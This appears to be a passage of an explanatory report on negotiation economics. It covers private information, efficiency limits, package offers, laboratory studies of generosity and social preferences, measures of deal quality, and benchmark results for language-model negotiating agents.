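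This risk can make unsupported claims more believable. *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2011) models states in dispute over two issues. A state that falsely claims it would fight over one of them may lose the chance to get what it really wants without a conflict. Its statements can therefore change what other states believe, even though making them requires no sacrifice.

A could also fix its target at 65 before asking. B would have no reason to lie, and the parties would agree on (1, 0.5, 0). But A has to choose this target without knowing B's weights. If B's weights are the same as A's, an offer worth 65 to A is worth at most 35 to B, and B might refuse it.

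B also has to believe that A's target is fixed. If B reveals its weights and A then raises its demand to 80, B gets 50 instead of 80. A can reassure B by making offers that B can accept immediately, or by letting B write the deal. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2018), in *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal*, describe a seller who tells the buyer what each good is worth to him and promises to accept any deal that gives him a gain of 35. The buyer can then look for the best deal for herself without telling the seller anything.

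People may not recognize when honesty is their best strategy. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, ran an experiment in which a large enough bonus for settling made truthful bids the best strategy, whatever the other side did. Participants kept shading their bids.

### Why private information causes lost deals

A fixed target makes it safe for B to be honest, but A will sometimes set it too high and lose a deal that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can avoid such losses entirely. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) sets out the result for a buyer and a seller of a single good, each of whom knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, neither party has to take part, no outsider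 provides a subsidy, and the parties are unsure whether a trade would be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can produce a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

Jackson and colleagues give an example with a single rug, which is worth 0 or 8 to Alice and 2 or 10 to Bob, with all four combinations equally likely. A sale is worthwhile unless Alice values the rug at 8 and Bob values it at 2. Suppose that every worthwhile sale went ahead, at these prices:

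| Alice's value | Bob's value | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 |

If Alice values the rug at 0 and says so, she gets 5 or 2, an average of 3.5. If she claims to value it at 8, she has an even chance of getting 8, an average of 4. So she lies, and if Bob values the rug at 2, no sale happens. The best procedure makes lying less attractive by allowing sales at 2 or 8 only five times out of six. Alice then expects 3.33 whether she lies or not. This loses about 5% of the possible gains.

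The general proof is similar. One way to make both parties honest is to pay each of them the entire gain from the trade, so that neither can profit by lying. But this requires paying out twice the gain that the trade produces. Charging the parties a fee for taking part can't cover the shortfall, because those who expect to gain least would refuse to pay much.

The losses can be larger when there are more possible values. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best procedure achieves 84% of the possible gains, and the parties trade only when the buyer's value is more than 0.25 above the seller's. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. They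 can work out afterwards that they missed it, but they must still walk away, because they would have named different prices if they had expected a second chance.

These losses arise because the parties don't know whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the seller's value was at most 0.4 and the buyer's at least 0.6, both would always accept a fixed price of 0.5. Likewise, when A and B both have reservation values of 0, any agreement is at least as good as none. A can fix its target at 50 and let B choose, and the result will be efficient whatever positive weights B has.

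Even when everyone knows that an agreement is better than no deal, private reservation values limit what an efficient procedure can do. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) shows that if the Pareto frontier is a straight line, the outcome of an always-efficient procedure can't depend on what the parties would get without a deal. The same holds for other frontiers if those fallbacks are independent, or if one party has at most two possible fallbacks. In an earlier example, a rival offer worth 30 raised B's utility by 15 under Nash's rule. If only B knew whether the offer existed, that rule would give B a reason to invent one.

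### When honesty requires an inefficient agreement

When a negotiation covers several issues, planning for an inefficient agreement may even be worthwhile. Pratt and Zeckhauser explain why with an example about dividing food and athletic supplies. In a simplified version with invented numbers, Rosa and Omar divide one crate of food and one of sports equipment. Only Rosa knows whether she is keen on the goods, and she is equally likely to be keen or not.

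| | Value of the food | Value of the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa, if keen | 6 | 10 |
| Rosa, if not keen | 2 | 1 |
| Omar | 2 | 7 |

A mediator wants the highest average joint gain. If the mediator knew whether Rosa was keen, they would give her both crates when she was, for a total of 16. When she wasn't, they would give Omar the equipment and either of them the food, for a total of 9 and an average of 12.5 across the two cases. But Rosa would always claim to be keen, because both crates are worth 3 to her even when she isn't.

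The mediator could fix Omar's utility at 7 and let Rosa choose. She would take the food whether she was keen or not, leaving Omar the equipment. She would have no reason to lie and the agreement would always be efficient, but the average joint gain would be only 11.

The mediator can raise the average to 11.5 with a different rule. If Rosa says she is keen, she gets all the equipment and half the food. If she says she isn't, she gets all the food and Omar gets all the equipment. If Rosa isn't keen, she gets 2 either way, so she gains nothing by lying. But the agreement is inefficient when Rosa is keen, because she could give Omar 30% of the equipment for the rest of the food, which would leave her equally well off and raise Omar's utility by 1.1.

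The mediator has to forbid that swap. If Rosa expected it, she could claim to be keen when she wasn't and end up with all the food and 70% of the equipment, worth 2.7 to her. Pratt and Zeckhauser show more generally that when the ideal division would tempt a party to lie, the least wasteful way to keep it honest usually involves some inefficient agreements. The parties must also commit not to renegotiate them, because expecting to improve an agreement after signing it can make people less honest beforehand.

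### When package offers restore efficiency

Private information does less damage when the parties know how much they could gain in total, as with Alice's four rugs, even if they don't know which deal achieves it. Jackson and colleagues explain that the parties can then bargain over shares of a known total, and that misstating a preference can only make the total smaller.

An example from *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) shows the connection with tied offers. A buyer values each of three items at 0.5. They cost the seller 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, so the parties should trade only the first and third. The buyer knows that the total possible gain is 0.2 but not what each item costs the seller. The buyer wants all of the gain and can make only one round of offers.

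The buyer subtracts 0.2 from its own value for every possible combination of items, so it offers 0.3 for any one item, 0.8 for any two and 1.3 for all three. These seven offers are all worth 0.2 to the buyer. The seller would lose money on six of them and break even on the other, which is for the first and third items together, so it accepts that one. (In practice, the buyer would have to add a little to the price.) The outcome is efficient, but the buyer is completely selfish, and the seller gains nothing from being allowed to choose among the tied offers.

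If the buyer could only make offers for separate items, it would have to offer 0.5 for each to guarantee an efficient outcome, and would gain nothing. It would therefore offer less and risk losing worthwhile trades.

The published study by Jackson and colleagues supports this theory with laboratory experiments. People could trade efficiently despite a lot of private information, but only if they were allowed to make sufficiently rich offers. They also suggest that bargaining over many issues at once might help explain why strikes are so rare. American workers had lost an average of only about 20 minutes a year to strikes since 1990. But employers and unions also deal with each other repeatedly, which could itself discourage strikes.

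Bochet and colleagues tested the theory with 510 people at the University of Valencia. Each buyer bargained with a seller over three items by exchanging price offers on a computer, without talking. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs were random numbers from 0 to 33, so about half the items were worth trading. After the first minute, there was a 4% chance every ten seconds that the negotiation would end. The table shows how many of the worthwhile items people traded. A small gain means 8 or less.

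| What the parties knew | Items with a small gain | All worthwhile items |
|---|---|---|
| Their own values only | 57% | 76% |
| The total gain, with offers on single items only | 54% | 72% |
| The total gain, with package offers allowed | 72% | 79% |
| Everything | 81% | 82% |

Knowing the total gain helped with the small-gain items only when people could make package offers. Package offers helped only in negotiations with more than one item worth trading, as the theory predicts.

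But people were less likely to agree on items with a gain above 15 when they had more information. They traded 91% of these items when they knew only their own values, 85% when they knew the total and could offer packages, and 79% when they knew everything. Bochet and colleagues attribute this to people taking more risks and disagreeing about what was fair once they could see how much was at stake. Participants who had demanded more than half in a separate bargaining game were less likely to reach agreement.

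The participants didn't use packages as the theory recommends, either. They usually started with single items, and once they had traded one, they no longer knew how much gain remained. They also didn't ask for the same amount from every combination, which the theory calls for. When people knew the total gain, the average single-item offer claimed about 52% of it for the proposer, compared with 61% for a two-item package and 78% for a three-item package. Other players therefore had good reason to be wary of the larger packages.

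Packages may also help one side much more than the other. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) analyses a seller who can offer any combination of many goods. As the number of goods grows, the total gain per good approaches the same level whether the parties negotiate the goods together or separately. But negotiating them together drives the buyer's gain per good towards zero, while it stays positive under separate negotiation. A buyer's average value across many goods is easy to predict, so the seller can set the bundle's price per good close to it. In the bargaining model by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, by contrast, the package deal was best for both sides.

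With only two items, the result also depends on who owns them. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties who can pay each other, and who privately know what each asset is worth to them alone and as part of the pair. When the assets are different, they find:

| | Each party owns one asset | One party owns both |
|---|---|---|
| Worth more together than separately | Efficiency is possible | Efficiency is impossible |
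| Worth less together than separately | Efficiency is impossible | Efficiency is possible |

If one firm owns two patents that are worth more together than separately, the efficient outcome always keeps them together. The firms are then effectively trading a single good, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies. If each firm owns one of the patents, completing the pair can be worth so much to the buyer that the firms make the deal despite their incentives to misstate their values. When the patents are worth less together than separately, a firm that owns both may want to sell one. In the model, a pair can even be worth less than one of its assets alone, as might happen with patents that have high maintenance fees.

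### Rivals and repeated dealings

All of this assumes that B's gain doesn't hurt A. If B is a competitor, it might use the money it saves on this deal to undercut A later. Suppose each point B gains eventually reduces A's score by 0.1 points. A's three tied offers are then worth 42, 45 and 48 to A, and the best for A, (0, 1, 1), is the worst for B. The offers had seemed tied only because A's original scores left out the harm from B's gains.

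A should include the future harm in its utility function before looking for ties. Write c for the harm to A from each point that B gains. If A wants to do as well as it would under the even split, counting this harm, the best packages for B are:

| Harm per point (c) | Package | A's utility before the harm | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 50 | 80 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.09, 0) | 52.7 | 77.3 |
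| 0.5 | (1, 0.33, 0) | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 65 | 65 |

Even if A later loses a full point for each point B gains, A can match the even split while giving B 15 more points. When rivalry makes A lose c points for each point B gains, A's weight on each issue rises by c times B's weight. The ratio of A's weight to B's therefore rises by c on every issue, so the issues stay in the same order under the ratio rule and A keeps more of them.

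If B also loses d points for each point that A gains, the order stays the same as long as c × d is less than 1. When c × d reaches 1, the parties' interests are completely opposed, so A can't help B without hurting itself. This happens, for example, if each party cares only about how far ahead of the other it is.

A generous offer can also hurt A in later negotiations with B. If B gets 80 this year, it may refuse to accept 65 next year. Compared with agreeing on (1, 0.5, 0) each time, A would then lose 15 in every later negotiation, or 150 over ten, which is three times what this year's deal is worth to A. A can reduce this risk by explaining why it is making the offer, or by agreeing with B to alternate between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which gives each an average of 65. But the experiment by Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft suggests that a counterpart who leaves satisfied may be easier to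 work with next time.

B also has to consider later negotiations. If it reveals its weights this year, A will know next year that B can still get 50 from a package worth 80 to A, and may raise its target. A fixed target for one negotiation doesn't protect B from this. People who deal with each other repeatedly may still prefer openness to haggling. Di Cagno, Ferrari and colleagues point out in *Transparent Dealing instead of Insider Haggling* that it is not unusual for parties with private information to enter a long-term transparent deal instead of keeping it to themselves and bargaining afresh each time.

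## What people choose when helping the other side costs them nothing

The strategic reasons for giving B more depend on B being able to refuse the offer, delay a deal or remember how A behaved. Experimenters can remove these reasons by paying the chooser a fixed amount, letting them decide only how much a stranger gets, and keeping both people anonymous. Similar situations arise outside the laboratory. *Equity versus Efficiency?* (Güth, Pull and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an adviser on a fixed fee, consulted only once, who could give better advice at negligible cost.

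### What each motive predicts

When all the options pay the same, a chooser who cares only about their own money has no reason to prefer one over another. They might pick at random, take the first option on the page or go for the largest number. If most people choose the same way, something other than self-interest is probably guiding them.

If the utilities in the three-issue example are amounts of money, A gets 50 from each of its three tied offers. Each of the other motives would lead A to choose a different one.

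| Motive | What A wants | A's choice | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The largest total | (1, 0, 0) | 80 |
| Equality | The smallest gap | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50 |
| Competitiveness | The largest lead over B | (0, 1, 1) | 20 |
| Self-interest alone | The most money for A | Any of them | 80, 50 or 20 |

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a formula that covers all four motives. Leaving aside reactions to earlier behavior, a person values an outcome at

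own payoff + w × (other person's payoff − own payoff)

The weight w can differ depending on whether the other person is ahead or behind. Both values are zero for a selfish person, positive for someone who cares about efficiency, and negative for someone competitive. For someone who dislikes inequality, w is negative when the other person is ahead and positive when they are behind.

If the chooser's own payoff is fixed, only the sign of w affects the choice. A person with w = 0.01 makes the same choice as one with w = 0.4. These experiments can therefore detect goodwill too weak to make someone give up even a small part of their own payoff, but they can't measure how strong it is.

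### Choosing between two amounts

Charness and Rabin asked 26 people at Berkeley to choose whether another participant would get 400 or 750 units, with 100 units worth $1. The chooser got 400 either way. Most (69%) gave the other person 750, although that was more than they got themselves. The other 31% may have disliked inequality or wanted the other person to have less, but their choice doesn't show which.

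In other versions, the other person moved first and could either take a fixed outcome or let the chooser decide. The choosers had to say what they would do before learning what the other person had done.

| What the other person gave up | Amounts the chooser could give them | Choosers | Gave the larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no earlier move) | 400 or 750 | 26 | 69% |
| 750 for themselves, 0 for the chooser | 400 or 750 | 36 | 94% |
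| 550 for each of them | 400 or 750 | 36 | 67% |
| 450 for themselves, 900 for the chooser | 200 or 400 | 26 | 65% |
| 100 for themselves, 1,000 for the chooser | 75 or 125 | 32 | 66% |

In the second row, the other person had given up a sure 750, which meant the chooser got 400 instead of nothing. Nearly everyone returned the favor. That version took place in Barcelona, but location probably doesn't explain the difference between 69% and 94%, since about two-thirds of choosers gave the larger amount in a similar Barcelona test with no earlier move.

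In the third row, the other person had passed up an equal split in the hope of getting 750, and that decision cost the chooser 150. The chooser could have punished this for free, but the share of choosers who gave less was about the same as when the other person had made no earlier move. Charness and Rabin had not expected this.

The last two rows are harder to explain by a dislike of inequality. Giving the larger amount was both more efficient and more equal, since it would have made the two payoffs the same, but about a third of choosers still gave the smaller one. They may have been retaliating, because the other person's move had cost them 500 or 875 units. Some may also have wanted to finish ahead.

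An earlier slight mattered much more when helping reduced the chooser's own payoff. In another version, the chooser had to give up 25 units to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750. About half did so when there had been no earlier move. When the other person had first passed up an outcome that gave them 550 each, only 18% did so at Berkeley and 7% in Barcelona.

Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of research, note that the 69% result is also compatible with selfishness, because giving the larger amount cost nothing. In an extreme case, 62% of the choosers could have been indifferent and tossed a coin. Half of them, or 31% of all choosers, would then have given 750 by chance, and only the other 38% would have needed to care about the other person to bring the total to 69%.

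Choices among many amounts are more informative. Charness and Rabin describe an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf in which 108 people each kept 600 and chose any amount from 300 to 1,200 for someone else. Of these people, 74% chose the maximum, 10% chose exactly 600, and 8% chose less than 600. People choosing at random would hardly ever have picked 1,200, though an indifferent person might be drawn to the top of the scale.

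### The generosity game

The generosity game also gives the chooser more than two options. Güth, Levati and Ploner (2009), in *Making the World a better Place*, ran it in Jena with 384 participants. In each pair, the proposer chose the total in whole euros and always received €6 of it, and the responder received the rest. For each of three ranges of totals, 32 pairs played without a veto, and in another 32 the responder could reject the proposal and leave both with nothing.

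| Possible totals | Responder's payoff | Chose the highest total, no veto | Chose the highest total, veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7 to €11 | €1 to €5 | 65.6% | 96.9% |
| €13 to €17 | €7 to €11 | 46.9% | 62.5% |
| €7 to €17 | €1 to €11 | 46.9% | 50% |

The three motives lead to different choices only in the widest range. There, a proposer motivated by efficiency would choose a total of €17, one motivated by equality €12, and one motivated by competitiveness €7. Without a veto, 15 of the 32 proposers chose €17, ten chose €12 and two chose €7. In the lowest range, efficiency and equality both lead to the highest total. In the range from €13 to €17, equality and competitiveness both lead to the lowest total, which a quarter of proposers chose when there was no veto.

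Güth and colleagues combined the three ranges to estimate how common each motive was. When a choice fitted two motives, they divided it between those motives in the proportions found in the widest range. They estimated that about 44% of proposers without a veto cared about efficiency, 25% about equality and 3% about getting ahead, while more than a quarter fitted none of these descriptions.

Some of the unclassified proposers may have been selfish and picked a total arbitrarily. Other selfish proposers may have happened to pick the highest total, and the estimate would count them as caring about efficiency. The researchers' test could not rule out random choice for the range from €13 to €17. But random choice would put only about six of 32 proposers at €17, whereas 15 chose it without a veto and 20 with one, so chance seems unlikely to explain all of those choices.

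The range of options also affected what people chose. In the widest range without a veto, 29 of the 32 proposers chose a total of €11 or more, but only 21 chose €11 when it was the maximum. If proposers were only trying to get as close as possible to a preferred total, these numbers should have been about the same. A negotiator's choice among tied offers may likewise depend on which other offers they have considered.

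### What a selfish proposer should do about a veto

About half of the responders said they would reject a total of €7 or €8, giving up €1 or €2 so that the proposer would lose €6. More responders accepted as the total rose, and almost all did once they got about as much as the proposer. In the range from €13 to €17, where the responder always got more than the proposer, nearly everyone accepted every total.

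These responders were fairly tolerant compared with those in the standard ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a fixed sum and the other can reject the division. This is a little surprising, because a mean proposer in the standard game keeps more money, while a low total here didn't save the proposer any money.

The veto can give a selfish proposer a reason to be generous. A total of €7 has about an even chance of acceptance, so it is worth €3 on average to the proposer, while a total of €11 is almost certain to bring the full €6. This explains why 31 of 32 proposers chose €11 in the lowest range when there was a veto. But responders almost always accepted both €12 and €17, so the veto gave a selfish proposer no reason to prefer €17.

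The proposers' behavior fits this reasoning. Adding a veto made a statistically significant difference only in the lowest range, where every total left the responder with less than the proposer. Levati (2012) likewise reports in *An experimental study of the generosity game* that a veto does not always affect generosity.

The same reasoning applies to A's three tied offers. B's reservation value is 0, so (0, 1, 1) is better for B than no deal, but it gives B only 20 while A gets 50. If B rejected such offers half the time, (0, 1, 1) would be worth only 25 to A on average. Even a selfish A who is certain of B's reservation value should therefore avoid it. But fear of offending B gives A no reason to choose (1, 0, 0) over the even split. A needs some goodwill to do that, or one of the strategic reasons, such as doubt about B's reservation value.

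### Does everyone prefer the larger total?

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) also found that efficiency mattered more than equality. One of their tasks gave the chooser the same payoff under three allocations. They concluded that a mixture of efficiency, selfishness and concern for whoever has least could explain most choices.

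People sometimes give up a larger total to protect the person who would get least. Charness and Rabin had some people choose how to divide money between two others, with no effect on their own pay. Just over half chose 750 for one and 375 for the other over 400 each. Only 18% chose 1,200 for one and nothing for the other over 400 each, although that total was even larger. This conflict doesn't arise among A's tied offers, because the offer with the largest total still gives A 50 and gives B more than 50.

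Engelmann and Strobel's participants were students of economics and business. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt, in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, argue that this partly explains the result, because such students have chosen a subject where efficiency is valued and learn in their first semester that it is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found a much weaker preference for efficiency among non-economists.

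This criticism applies less to the generosity game, because only about 8% of its participants studied economics or business. But they were all students, who may not be typical of the wider population. Fehr and Charness collect results from a test that sorts people into four types, based on choices between an equal split and various unequal ones. The table shows the range across five student samples and four surveys of the wider population in Denmark, Germany and the United States. Two of the surveys used the same German panel.

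| Type | Likely choice among A's tied offers | Students | Wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | (1, 0, 0) | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Averse to inequality | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | (0, 1, 1) | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | Any of them | 29–58% | 5–20% |

In every student sample, altruists far outnumbered people averse to inequality. People averse to inequality were the largest group in the American survey and both German surveys, while altruists were the largest in the Danish survey. Including an equal split in every question might encourage equal choices, but a study with a different reference point found similar results. If the wider population chose among tied offers as the table suggests, the even split could be more popular than the student experiments imply.

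The preference for the larger total can disappear among students too. In Güth, Pull and colleagues' three-person game, the proposer and one other player had fixed payoffs, and the proposer chose the third player's payoff, from 0 to 10. When both fixed payoffs were 6, the proposer could give everyone 6, and hardly anyone chose the maximum. Proposers cared mainly about efficiency when the fixed payoffs were 9 and 3, which made it impossible to give all three the same amount.

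In the two-person game, by contrast, nearly half of the proposers chose the highest total even when they could have chosen an equal split. With three people, raising one payoff above the others may look like favoritism. A negotiator might also see it as favoritism to give one client much better terms than another, even if the better terms cost nothing.

Two studies by Iriberri and Rey-Biel suggest that people are less generous when helping reduces their own payoff. In *Elicited beliefs and social information in modified dictator games* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2013), 120 people could keep the most money for themselves, give up one unit to raise someone else's payoff by two to seven units, or give up one unit to lower it by the same amount. The researchers classified 47% as selfish, 21% as averse to inequality, 19% as seeking the larger total and 13% as competitive. Aversion to inequality was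 thus slightly more common than seeking the larger total, the reverse of the ranking in the generosity game.

The two rankings don't necessarily conflict. In this study, someone who would help for free but wouldn't pay even €0.25, the value of one unit, counts as selfish. Iriberri and Rey-Biel say their design cannot separate such people from those who don't care at all, and that an earlier study found the first group to be very common. People in that group would choose (1, 0, 0), because their concern for B affects their choice only when their own payoff is tied.

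The types were not very stable, either. When people made the same choices again, about half of those who had not been selfish changed type, and behavior became more selfish overall. In Iriberri and Rey-Biel's *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, choices also depended on whether people knew which role they would have. When they didn't, paying to help was the most common choice, at 64%. When they did, 69% chose selfishly, and the share who paid to hurt the other person rose from 1% to 11%.

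Charness and Rabin's participants knew they would play both roles, with different partners, which may have made them more generous, though the researchers doubted that this mattered much. Participants in the generosity game had only one role and knew which it was, so this concern doesn't apply there.

### From laboratory choices to negotiations

Choosers in these experiments could see exactly how much each option gave the other person. Negotiators usually have to work this out, and many start from the fixed-pie assumption that the other side wants the opposite of what they want. A negotiator who wants to help may therefore choose (0, 1, 1) by mistake. The 69% figure comes from people who knew how to help, so we can't infer from it how often negotiators choose the best tied offer for the other side.

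Negotiators may also feel less goodwill toward an opponent than toward a passive recipient. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) of 297 estimates from 41 articles. When one person simply divided money, the average w was −0.27 when the other person was ahead and 0.39 when they were behind. In strategic games, where players are more likely to see each other as opponents, the averages were −0.73 and 0.21. Applying Charness and Rabin's formula to A's tied offers gives these values:

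| A's tied offer | Value to A with the weights from simple division | Value to A with the weights from strategic games |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 42 | 28 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 50 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 38 | 44 |

Either set of weights breaks the tie, and A would choose the even split. If the even split were unavailable, A would prefer (1, 0, 0) with the first set and (0, 1, 1) with the second. These weights are averages, however, and may describe few people. A minority who strongly dislike being behind can make the average negative even if most people would happily choose (1, 0, 0).

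A negotiator also has to know that they are behind before they can mind it. This is easy when both payoffs are shown in euros on the same screen, but much harder when one side cares about a delivery date and the other about a warranty. In such negotiations, a dislike of inequality may matter less than in the laboratory, unless the parties focus on something they can compare, such as the price.

The participants had also done nothing to earn the money, so an equal split was a natural standard of fairness. In real deals, the parties often contribute different amounts of work or money, or take different risks. In experiments that Fehr and Charness review, people kept more for themselves when they had produced the money or earned the right to divide it, and they also respected what the other person had earned. A may therefore regard 80 for B and 50 for itself as fair if B has contributed more,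 but may object even to an equal split if its own contribution was larger.

Anonymity removes friendship, reputation and the prospect of future business, any of which could change a negotiator's choice. The small stakes may matter less. Fehr and Charness note that people have shown concern for others' payoffs in experiments with as much as $10,000 at stake, though the standard experiments they describe involve giving up money. In everyday life, people also often help others while giving up little or nothing. The examples in Fehr and Charness (2025), *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, include giving a stranger directions and helping a colleague at work.

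## Measuring an agreement and improving it afterwards

Two parties who have signed a contract usually know what it is worth to them, but not what else they could have signed. A researcher or mediator who knows both utility functions can identify those alternatives. Suppose A and B split every issue evenly. The deal (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives each of them 50, and five of the other 26 offers are better for at least one party and no worse for the other.

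| Offer | A's utility | B's utility | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 50 | 80 | Yes |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 65 | 65 | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 60 | 55 | No |
| (0.5, 1, 0) | 55 | 60 | No |

The even split is therefore inefficient. To say how inefficient, one needs a measure, and the common measures can rank the same deals differently.

### What the usual measures leave out

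The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Anyone can calculate it without knowing the parties' preferences, but because it ignores those preferences, it counts (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0) as equal successes. It also counts deals that give a party less than its reservation value, which that party should have refused. If no package is acceptable to both sides, the best agreement rate is zero.

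The distance to the frontier is the straight-line distance between a deal and the nearest efficient one, on a chart with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other. The efficient offer nearest to the even split is (1, 0.5, 0), which is worth 15 more to each party, so the distance is √(15² + 15²), or 21.2. A distance of 0 means the deal is efficient. But the nearest efficient offer isn't always one that both parties would accept. Under (0, 1, 0), A gets 30 and B gets 70. The nearest efficient offer, (0.5, 0, 0), is 20.6 away and would give A only 25. Both would prefer (1, 0, 0) to their deal, although it is further away, at 22.4.

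The even split has a joint gain of 100 out of a possible 130, or 77% of the maximum. This measure makes sense only if the two utility scales are comparable, and it can make a poor deal look respectable. Even the worst of the 27 offers has a joint gain of 70, or 54% of the maximum, and parties who picked an offer at random would also average 77%. On a scale from the worst joint gain to the best, the even split scores only 50%.

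Fairness measures compare what the two parties get. The simplest is the gap between their utilities. Another is the smaller of the two, which researchers sometimes call egalitarian welfare. The table applies all these measures to five deals.

| Deal | Utilities of A and B | Distance to frontier | Share of maximum joint gain | Gap | Smaller utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 65, 65 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 65 |
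| (1, 0, 0) | 50, 80 | 0 | 100% | 30 | 50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50, 50 | 21.2 | 77% | 0 | 50 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 100, 0 | 0 | 77% | 100 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 35, 35 | 42.4 | 54% | 0 | 35 |

A deal in which A takes everything has the same joint gain as the even split. The even split has the same gap between the parties' utilities as a deal that is 15 points worse for each of them. The lower of the two utilities is also the same in the even split as in a deal that gives B 30 more points. The Nash product increases with both efficiency and equality, so you can't tell from a low product which of them is missing.

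Researchers who average over many negotiations also have to decide how to count those that end without agreement. Suppose one pair of agents agrees on (1, 0.5, 0) half the time and otherwise reaches no deal, while another pair always splits every issue evenly. Among completed deals, the first pair's average joint gain is 130 and the second pair's is 100. If failures count as 0, the first pair's average falls to 65, below the second pair's.

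### How close language models come to the frontier

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu et al., 2026) tests language models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 buying and selling tasks. The models negotiate the price of a product, taxi ride, meal delivery or apartment, along with terms such as delivery speed, return policy or length of lease. Each side has private monetary values for these terms. A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller and leaves the joint gain unchanged, so only the other terms can affect efficiency. To reach the frontier, the buyer and seller must set each of these other terms at the level where its combined value to them is highest.

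Each model played both sides, with at most 20 rounds per negotiation. In the last column, failed negotiations count as 0, as do deals that left either side worse off than no deal.

| Model | Negotiations that ran out of time | Average share of maximum joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 35% |
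| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% |

For agreed contracts alone, the averages ranged from 57% for InternVL3 to 67% for Gemini. Running out of time can explain only a small part of InternVL3's drop from 57% to 29%. Most of the drop probably comes from agreements in which the buyer or the seller lost money.

Liu and colleagues counted a contract as reaching the frontier if it came within 5 percentage points of the maximum joint gain. Claude reached it most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 reached it in 14.5%. For every model, at most 8.9% of agreements were both efficient and fair. The fairness test was rather lenient, since a 72–28 split of the maximum joint gain would have passed.

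Before each message, the agents wrote private notes about their opponent, a simple kind of opponent model. When Liu and colleagues removed this step for Qwen, its overall score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in negotiations with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. The maximum score is 100, and any acceptable deal earns about 20 points. However, the template for the notes covered only the opponent's reservation price and tactics, not how much the opponent cared about delivery or returns, which an agent needs to know to choose good terms. A more elaborate method that simulated the opponent raised Qwen's score only from 24.5 to 25.9 on a subset of 32 tasks.

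*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses a simpler test, which makes it easier to see how agents miss the frontier. In the basic version, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the second agent's values are the reverse. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, their joint gain is 400 points. An even split of both goods yields 300 points, or 75% of that.

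Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with two small models. The agents either talked freely or had to make offers in a set format. In a third condition, a program also checked each message against the rules before delivering it. The table gives the average share of the maximum joint gain that the agents achieved when they agreed.

| Model | Free conversation | Set format | Set format with checks |
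|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, both models did about as well as an even split. With the set format, Llama 4 Scout did as well as if each agent had received about two-thirds of the good it valued more. These comparisons with the basic version are approximate because the values varied between trials. The checks did little to raise average efficiency, which makes sense because they enforced the rules of the exchange and didn't search for better trades. They made the results more consistent, especially for the smaller model.

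Even the agreement rate was hard to measure. In one set of 30 free conversations with Llama 3.1, the scoring program found 27 agreements. Albayaydh and Zhao read the other three transcripts and found agreements in two of them. In one of these, the agents had settled on 60 units of one good and 40 of the other without using the word "ACCEPT", which the program searched for.

### When high efficiency is easy

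Language models came much closer to the maximum in Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of supply contracts. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units to order and how much to pay in total, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Liang and Xu tested nine models:

| Group | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max |
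| Middle | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-32B |
| Weakest | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B |

In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint gain. The strongest models averaged 98.9% of that maximum and the weakest averaged 91.0%.

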